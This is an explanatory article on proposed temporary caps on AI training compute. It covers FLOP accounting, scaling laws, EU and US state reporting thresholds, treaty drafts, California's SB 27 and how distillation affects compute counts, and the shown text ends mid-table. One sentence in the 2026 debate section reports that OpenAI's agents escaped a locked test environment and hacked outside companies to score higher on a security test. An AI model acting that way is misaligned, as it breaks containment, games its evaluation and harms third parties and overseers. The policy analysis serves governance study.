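# Temporary Caps on AI Training Compute and the Case for Narrow AI

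## The basic ideas and the origin of the proposal

A compute cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a set amount of compute, the calculation that computer chips do to train or run such a system. Proposed caps are generally temporary. They would hold until somebody can show how to build more capable systems safely, and in the meantime useful work would continue with existing models and with narrow systems built for particular tasks. No government has adopted a cap, but several have adopted a milder rule that is based on the same quantity and is easily confused with a cap.

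### Training, post-training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a plan for using them to turn an input into an output. At the start, the weights are more or less arbitrary and the outputs are worthless. In a training run, a program feeds the model examples from a body of data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this step an enormous number of times. The first stage of training a language model, pre-training, uses a huge and varied collection of text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes pre-training as the stage that builds the model's general knowledge.

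Post-training is further training of an existing model. Developers may train the model on examples of a particular task, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the score for each attempt guides changes to its weights. They can also transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one by distillation, which means training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs.

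Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular product gives so many answers that their total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A cap on training does not restrict inference, so its advocates can promise that today's products would keep working.

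### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten: 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second, whereas FLOP measures the total, like the distance a car has travelled.

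*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives a worked example using Nvidia's A100, a chip specialised for AI calculation. At its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, an A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. By the same arithmetic, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time because the chips fall short of their rated speed.

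The difference between FLOP and FLOP/s matters for the law because a limit in FLOP applies to a training run, however slowly it proceeds, and one in FLOP/s to a computing centre, whatever its owner does with it.

### Scaling laws

Regulators care about compute because of what researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase compute along with the amount of data and the number of weights, a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Practical abilities tend to improve too, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring rather than to the models. Either way, developers have acted on the scaling trend. Heim and Koessler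 estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Scaling laws describe what more compute achieves with given methods, but the methods keep changing. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data, lowers the compute needed for a given capability. This is a lasting problem for any rule that sets a fixed compute limit.

### Narrow and general-purpose AI

Narrow AI is designed and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks. A program that looks for tumours in medical scans, for example, cannot draft a letter or plan a journey. General-purpose AI, such as the model behind ChatGPT, performs many kinds of task, including ones it was not specifically trained for.

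California has put something close to the second idea into law. Its statute on advanced AI, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers only "foundation models", which it defines as models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The statute does not cover a tumour detector, which meets none of these conditions.

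Advocates of a cap worry about general-purpose AI, and above all about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of them favour what they call Tool AI. This category is wider than narrow AI and includes any system that stays under human control because it lacks full autonomy, full generality or very high capability.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

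A cap bans any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. Developers may still exceed a reporting threshold, but they must then notify an authority, run tests or publish documents.

A threshold of this milder kind is in force under the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

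The United States had a counterpart for a little over a year. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, companies had to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. A newer Trump order sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models", roughly the most capable of their day. It contains no compute figure and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

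Three states have since written 10^26 into their own laws:

| State | Status in December 2026 | What a developer above 10^26 must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as New York; the largest developers also need yearly outside audits from 2028 |

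The California date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird, and the Illinois date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's law in December 2025 and later signed an amending bill that brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In all three states, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

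The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This clause is close to a prohibition, but developers can satisfy it by filing a form and paying a fee, however large the model. Crowell & Moring estimated in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

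A compute cap differs from a compute threshold more than their shared unit suggests. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, an inexpensive way to identify models that deserve a closer look. They argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, because it is a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. Under a cap, compute alone determines whether a developer may train the model at all. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Advocates of a temporary cap would say that their proposal fits this description.

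### The calls of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within months, others had proposed limits based on a specific amount of training compute instead of a comparison with an existing model.

Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, was one of the first to propose such a cap. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) called for a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. The paper addresses the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, though its printed copy bears a later date. Miotti feared human extinction and traced that danger chiefly to scaling, which the paper describes as the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems by companies that hope to surpass human performance.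 Most AI research with concrete uses, such as cancer detection, does not depend on scaling, so on this view a cap could stop the dangerous work without affecting the rest.

Miotti argued for limiting compute, rather than testing finished systems, by criticizing the voluntary policies that AI companies were then adopting. Under these policies, a company keeps scaling until tests reveal a dangerous ability. The paper argues that there is no complete list of dangerous abilities, no reliable tests for them, and no proven safeguards to use if a test finds one. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that its product is safe before it proceeds. A compute limit is also practical because a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it begins.

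In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) then turned the idea into a draft treaty that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft combines a compute cap with a lower threshold. States would prohibit civilian and military AI systems above the cap, and developers of systems between the threshold and the cap would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would also declare where their large concentrations of advanced chips are and meet at least once a year to review the cap. The draft goes further than a cap on new training runs because it bans possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would also have withdrawn existing models above the cap.

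### Why advocates call the cap temporary

Under the draft treaty, a new international agency would study how to control very capable systems, and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The preamble acknowledges the benefits that advanced AI could bring. Miotti objects to building such systems before anyone knows how to control them, and the cap is meant to allow time to learn how.

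"Temporary" means different things in the two proposals. The March 2023 letter specified a period of months, while the treaty sets a condition with no date, so the ban stays if nobody ever meets the condition. The upper limit would also fall in the meantime, because Miotti expected algorithmic progress to make dangerous systems possible with less and less compute. Unused chips and methods build up during a cap and could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, a risk the field calls a compute overhang.

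The plans that followed in 2025 made the compute cap part of larger programmes that included chip supervision and international agreements. Some writers argued for preventing the development of autonomous, smarter-than-human general AI and putting the effort into trustworthy tools instead.

### The debate of 2026

Until June 2026, calls to slow down had come mostly from outside the leading companies. That month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or briefly halt frontier development, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reported. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety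 slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training over the incident, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy has 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) soon afterwards reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. In their view, society may therefore need extra time, but competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone, and the means of slowing everyone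 together do not yet exist.

The letter's signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin or propose a limit in FLOP. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to have ready if slowing down ever became necessary. The letter is good evidence that senior people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but weak evidence that they want a compute cap.

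More concrete proposals soon followed. In August, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of capability arrives. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) presented a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models as the simplest option, and as a stopgap until there were rules under which training could resume. Those rules would govern how a company divides its compute among serving customers, safety work and research, not the size of individual training runs.

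In September 2026 the legislators who sponsored the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois urged the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Their statement presented the agreement as an addition to government action, needed because the technology was likely to move faster than governments could (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Amodei published a call for a slowdown the same month, and heads of other companies joined it (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

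On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced two bills that would go beyond reporting requirements and set binding limits. SB 27 would restrict the share of its compute that a very large developer may spend on frontier research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). SB 11 would impose a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Neither is law, and Congress could block both. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan federal draft, not yet formally introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

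## What is capped and how it is counted

A law can limit the total FLOP used in a training run, the speed of a computing centre in FLOP/s, the number of accelerators linked together, the electricity they draw, or the share of a company's compute that goes into research. Many proposals combine two of these, because there is often an obvious way to get around a limit on one by increasing another.

### Total training compute

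Proposals usually cap the total FLOP of a single training run. According to the scaling laws, this roughly limits how capable a newly trained model can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher.

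The developer is in the best position to measure this quantity and, as Miotti noted, can do so in advance because its engineers choose the size of the model and the amount of data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists as another advantage that the total can be checked afterwards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that outsiders could verify the total by monitoring the chips. Anyone without access to the chips or the logs has to estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and the leading companies rarely publish either.

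A limit on each training run does not limit a company's total compute. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, a company could still carry out a thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each, or 10^26 in all, and could run its finished models as much as it liked. A cap that counted only floating-point operations would also miss whole-number (integer) operations, which chips can perform too, so President Biden's order covered both.

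### Converting FLOP into time, electricity and money

A simple formula connects a limit in FLOP with the hardware that could reach it:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation would take about 720 days with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in that format, so 16 chips at half that speed perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP each second and finish in 6.25 × 10^7 seconds. With the more precise 16-bit numbers, the chip is half as fast and the run takes about 1,450 days, almost four years. MIRI's figure of 730 days fits the 8-bit case, though MIRI doesn't state the number format.

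The same arithmetic gives chip-hours, meaning hours of work by one chip. The table assumes each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts (700 watts for the chip and about as much again for the rest of the server and the cooling) and rents for $2 an hour. The lower figure in each range is for 8-bit numbers and the higher for 16-bit.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 280,000 to 560,000 | 280 million to 560 million |
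| Electricity | 390 to 780 megawatt-hours | 390 to 780 gigawatt-hours |
| Rent | $0.6 million to $1.1 million | $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion |

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore uses about as much electricity as 35 to 70 American homes do in a year. MIRI also puts its cost at around a million dollars, which a start-up or a university could pay. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about four months, even with 8-bit numbers. Only a few companies and governments could attempt it, and they could hardly do so in secret.

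These conversions go out of date quickly. Nvidia's later B200 chip is more than twice as fast as the H100 with 8-bit numbers and draws only about 40% more power, so each FLOP takes less time and less electricity.

### Speed, linked chips and electrical power

A limit in FLOP/s can cover inference, the running of finished models, which a training limit does not. In the technical appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes an inference limit of 10^20 FLOP/s in addition to his training cap. This is the rated 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100s. The limit would restrict how fast an AI system could work through a problem. He also wants stricter supervision of any tightly linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 500 H100s.

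An inspector can work out a cluster's peak speed from a list of its chips, without seeing any software. But a speed limit does not restrict how long the chips run. A cluster just below 10^18 FLOP/s, at 50% utilisation, would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, sixteen times MIRI's limit for a training run. A rule in FLOP/s also has to state which rated speed it means. The chips' rated speed doubles when they switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia advertises a further doubling for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern.

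Counting linked accelerators avoids that argument. In ordinary training the chips exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one place and join them with very fast cables, and an inspector who can enter the building can count them. MIRI's draft sets the monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. A cluster that small would need about two years to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI considers a run of that length unprecedented and thinks somebody might notice it, but concedes that monitors probably could not find every cluster of 16 chips, though a site with 100,000 is far easier to spot. A chip count also needs adjusting for each new generation, and it becomes harder to apply as developers learn to train one model across several sites with slower connections, because the rule must then define "linked".

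Electrical power is the easiest of these quantities to observe from outside, because the electricity supplier has a meter and a large site needs substations and cooling equipment that are visible from the air. A power limit would restrict a site's total rate of calculation, which makes it suitable only for very high limits. One megawatt supplies about 700 H100s, which could perform more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A developer who spread a run of 10^24 FLOP over a year would need only about 32 chips and 45 kilowatts, which could be hidden in an ordinary office building. A meter reading also doesn't distinguish training a new model from serving existing customers, so a strict power limit would restrict uses that advocates of a cap promise to protect. As chips became more efficient, the same power limit would also allow more calculation.

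### The research cap in California's SB 27

The limits described so far apply regardless of what the chips are used for. SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's bill, would instead limit compute used for frontier research and development (R&D), which includes training, experiments, and running AI agents that do research. From 1 April 2027, a "very large frontier developer" could devote no more than a set percentage of its compute to this work. The bill does not yet give the percentage.

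According to Lifland and colleagues, a company would fall under the cap if it had spent more than $1 billion on frontier R&D over the previous 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, without naming them.

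The bill also contains a waiting period to limit the use of AI systems to build their successors. For some time after last changing a frontier model's weights, developers could not use the model to automate frontier research. They could still train it further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the length of this period open as well. From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could slow progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

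A research cap covers the many small experiments that a limit on each run would miss, but it doesn't limit the size of any one run. If a company owned a million H100s and the cap were 20%, it could put 200,000 chips into a single training run and reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months. If it doubled its stock of chips, it could double its research compute without breaking the rule.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their long list of its defects carries some weight. Their main worry about the bill's design is that the cap and the waiting period apply only to work on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company might escape both by doing its research with smaller models, so they recommend removing or revising the exemption. A large developer might also benefit from research by start-ups that use its models, because that work would not count towards its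 cap.

They also object to the unit. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. If a company uses half its H100s for research with 16-bit numbers and half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers, research takes 50% of the chip-hours but only a third of the operations, because the chips serving customers perform twice as many operations an hour. The company could therefore truthfully report a figure for research that is a third lower than research's share of chip-hours.

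The bill relies on reports from the companies to check the figures. According to Newsweek, each developer would report monthly on how it divides its compute among risk mitigation, R&D and customers, with independent verification. Lifland and colleagues note that this verification would become compulsory only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon supports other parts of it but worries about compute caps set as a percentage.

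### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

Three weeks before the bill appeared, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, a scheme under which a company could calculate its research share in a way that outsiders might trust.

The company first logs all work on its chips, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. An entry for a research job also identifies the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started, so that an auditor can follow the chain. For inference, the log records which model ran and whether its outputs later went into training. It also includes the text of the exchange, unless the company has agreed by contract not to keep the customer's data.

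Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that do not. Dean and Larsen define the first category broadly to include training, experiments, data generation, the internal use of models for any of these, and projects that help both safety and capabilities. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. To add up hours on different chips, the company converts them into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents". It separately estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.

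The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios and any discrepancies that an independent auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. This makes it risky to hide a large capabilities project under a harmless label. The auditor then verifies the disclosure.

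Dean and Larsen illustrate the scheme with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that the company later trains on also counts towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%.

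In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

Dean and Larsen say the basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. The company could use someone else's chips or classify capabilities work as something harmless. Misclassification can also happen through wishful thinking, without any intent to deceive. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be held to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The scheme still improves on SB 27 in one important respect, because counting chip-hours removes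 the advantage of mixing number formats. However, the companies and the auditor would have to agree on how many H100s a newer chip counts as.

### Estimating a single run

A cap on training runs needs a different kind of bookkeeping. For a language model the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. The formula multiplies by 6 because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The computer uses two to process the token, multiplying by the weight and adding the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. By this formula, a model with 70 billion weights reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

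The formula is so common that people often use it in place of a measurement. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for the discovery of scaling laws, collected data on many sets of training runs and had to calculate compute with this formula for 12 of its catalogues. The other 18 came with a recorded compute figure, but in at least one the original researchers had also derived it from the formula, and in another a column labelled as FLOP held the number of parameters. An inspector who accepted that column as a record of compute would be wrong by many powers of ten.

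The European Commission (2025) explains how to count training compute in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that developers can base the count on either chip use or the model's design. The chip method rearranges the earlier formula and multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilisation. The design method counts the operations required by the model's structure.

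The formula 6 × parameters × tokens can give a lower total than a count of the operations the chips perform, even when both are reported honestly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The formula leaves out these extra operations, which can add up to a third to the total. A training run could therefore use 0.9 × 10^24 operations by the formula and 1.2 × 10^24 by the chip count, so whether it exceeded a cap of 10^24 would depend on which count was used.

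Models that use only some of their weights at a time create a much larger gap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 4 × 10^24 that MIRI quotes for the finished model. Counting all the weights, it gives 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much. The smaller figure is right because the chips skip the unused weights, but a law should specify that only the weights in use count.

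### Compute inherited from other models

Few developers now train a model entirely from scratch. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by writers at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, reports that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, on synthetic data (training material written by another model) and on reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The usual count adds up pre-training and post-training but omits most of the compute used for these methods. Epoch AI's published estimates leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, so they can be lower than the total under a stricter rule.

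Aguirre counts training compute using what he calls the compute causal graph. For any output of an AI model, the graph includes every earlier computation that could have changed that output. This covers the model's own training, the preparation of its data and, if another model wrote some of that data, that model's training. The graph extends back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. The model's training compute is the total FLOP in the part of the graph that produced the model.

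Aguirre spells out several consequences:

- A fine-tuned model, meaning one that a developer has adapted with further training, carries the full compute of the original as well as the compute for the fine-tuning and its data.
- A distilled model carries the training compute of both the student and the larger teacher.
- Synthetic data brings with it the compute of the model that wrote it.
- Trial models that people examine and discard do not count towards the one they keep.

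If a laboratory trains twenty models and a human picks the best, the rule on discarded trials excludes the compute used to train the other nineteen. If an AI agent makes the choice, the general definition seems to count that compute, because the results of those nineteen affected the outcome with no human in between. This difference could change totals considerably as companies hand more of their experiments to agents.

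Fine-tuning shows why a cap's level and counting method have to fit together. MIRI would allow people to keep using models from before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP. If Aguirre's rule counted all the compute already used to train those larger models, any further training would break a 10^24 cap. MIRI's draft therefore gives post-training a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also treated fine-tuning separately. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a regulated model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

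The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result, as its provider, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot know or estimate its training compute, the company uses a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This test is used to assign legal duties. It would work poorly as a cap, because a series of developers could each add just under a third without any of them reaching the limit.

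### A worked case of distillation

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 8 billion weights on 2.1 trillion tokens of text, which takes 10^23 FLOP by the formula. The text comes from a teacher model with 400 billion weights that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token. If the teacher generated all of the student's training text, that took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, seventeen times as much as training the student.

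| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Cap of 10^24 | EU threshold of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1 × 10^23 | Below | Below | Below |
| Also the writing of the text | 1.8 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Also the teacher's training | 5.2 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |

The student is the same in every row, but the totals differ by a factor of about 500. Under a 10^24 cap, whether the student is legal depends only on the counting rule. Aguirre's rule gives the largest total, but his cap is high enough to allow this student and would affect distillation only from teachers whose training compute is close to 10^27.

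*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also argues for a broad count. It recommends that developers include all the compute they spend upstream of the final system, mainly to close what it calls the distillation loophole. The 2024 recommendations of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leave that loophole open because they let a developer count the student's training without the teacher's. The count could also depend on whether the developer owns the teacher. Read literally, the principle covers compute that the developer itself spends, so a start-up that bought the teacher's text from a larger company might leave out the teacher's training. Aguirre's graph includes the computation regardless of who paid for it, but to apply his rule the start-up would need to know the teacher's training compute, which the larger company may well keep secret.

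A broad count can include the same compute more than once. If ten student models learn from one teacher, each student's total includes the teacher's full 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so adding up their totals counts the teacher's compute ten times. This does no harm when the legal limit applies to each model separately, but it would badly distort a national compute budget, where officials would have to count each run only once.

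### Standard FLOPs and the European rules

Tracing every ancestor of a model is difficult in practice because the web is now full of AI-written text, and nobody can say which model wrote which page. A strict causal count would make every popular chatbot an ancestor of almost any new language model.

A 2023 scheme deals with this by setting a cutoff date. It too counts base models, the models that generated training data, and the ancestors of both, but only back to September 2021. A developer who starts from random weights and uses only data that provably existed before then need not trace anything further. This is much easier to check than Aguirre's "significant change" by a human, but a developer who wants the exemption cannot train on anything people have written since.

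The same scheme adjusts for number formats by counting in "standard FLOPs". One 8-bit multiplication counts as 1, a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7, a 16-bit one as 1.2, a 32-bit one as 1.3 and a 64-bit one as 1.33. The weights are meant to reflect how much each operation contributes to training, and could be revised after experiments that vary only the format. Under a cap of 10^24 standard FLOPs, a developer could perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations with 4-bit numbers but only 0.8 × 10^24 with 16-bit numbers. A plain FLOP count gives every format the same weight, so developers under a cap would have an incentive to make each operation more precise.

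The Commission's guidance falls between the narrow and the broad counts. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Biden order did not, according to Epoch AI. For Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained with an unusually large amount of synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates this compute at about a quarter of the pre-training budget. But existing policies typically don't count the compute used to train a teacher model, according to Epoch AI. In the worked case, the second row of the table is probably closest to the European total.

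A rough method is easier to defend in Europe, where the threshold only triggers reporting and an error of a third leads to unnecessary or missing paperwork. Under a cap, the same error would determine whether a model may be trained.

### Ambiguities that remain

How to count compute is still unsettled in several cases. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify loopholes in the existing thresholds involving fine-tuning, model reuse (including distillation), model expansion and inference. In model expansion, a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it, keeping what it has learned. The large model needs less training than it would from scratch, and a narrow count might include only the training done after the enlargement.

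In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer may use only some of them to adjust the weights. Every attempt takes compute, but the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens covers only the text the model learns from. An Epoch AI article finds that current rules entirely leave out the compute for building reward models. It also mentions Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers used other models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Aguirre's definition would in principle include all of this compute, but measuring it would require records that developers have little reason to keep today.

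It is also not always clear when a training run ends. Developers can keep updating a model for months, pausing to release new versions. If each update counts as a new run, a developer could exceed any cap through a series of small updates. If the cap applies to all the compute used over a model's life, routine corrections would eventually push a popular model over the limit, and its developer would have to stop updating it or start again with a new one.

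## Where the limit is set

Proposed limits on a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Nobody can calculate how much compute a dangerous system needs, so each number mainly reflects how much risk its proposers will accept and what other rules they want alongside the cap.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. The four figures it lists run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, whereas the reporting threshold is 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in the United States. But these four figures mark where oversight begins, and bans start higher. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for instance, reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbids anyone, including that laboratory, from exceeding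 2.5 × 10^25.

Two other plans set no fixed ceiling. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* relies on licences, and Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) proposes a limit that rises every year.

| Plan | Forbidden | Allowed under conditions | Who may exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Training above 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24, with evidence of safety | One international consortium |
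| Bilge, 2023 | Training above 2.5 × 10^25 | Above 10^23, in the joint laboratory only | Nobody |
| Nardo, 2023 | Training above a rising limit (6.3 × 10^24 in 2026) | No middle tier | Nobody |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Training above 10^27; running above 10^20 FLOP/s | Above 10^25, with registration | Nobody, until states agree to lift the cap |
| MIRI, 2025 | Training above 10^24; post-training above 10^23 | Above 10^22, with approval and monitoring | Nobody, apart from agreed carve-outs |
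| ControlAI | Listed capabilities, whatever the compute | Training above 10^25 and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, with a licence | No ceiling in FLOP |

ControlAI also published *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan by Miotti, Bilge and two others to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In its brief on regulators, the group proposes that each country turn its AI safety institute into a licensing authority. Applicants for a training licence would have to present plans for reducing risk, including a way to shut the system down. The threshold for data centres, 10^17 FLOP/s, is the rated speed of only about 50 H100s. Whether 10^25 FLOP worked as a cap would depend on how readily the regulator granted licences.

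### Which models the limits would have forbidden

The next table applies three of the limits to well-known models. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, are Epoch AI estimates quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's proposal. The GPT-4 figure is the one Nardo used, and the GPT-3 figure is 6 times its 175 billion weights times its 300 billion training tokens.

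| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10^24 | Nardo's limit for that year | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.8 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
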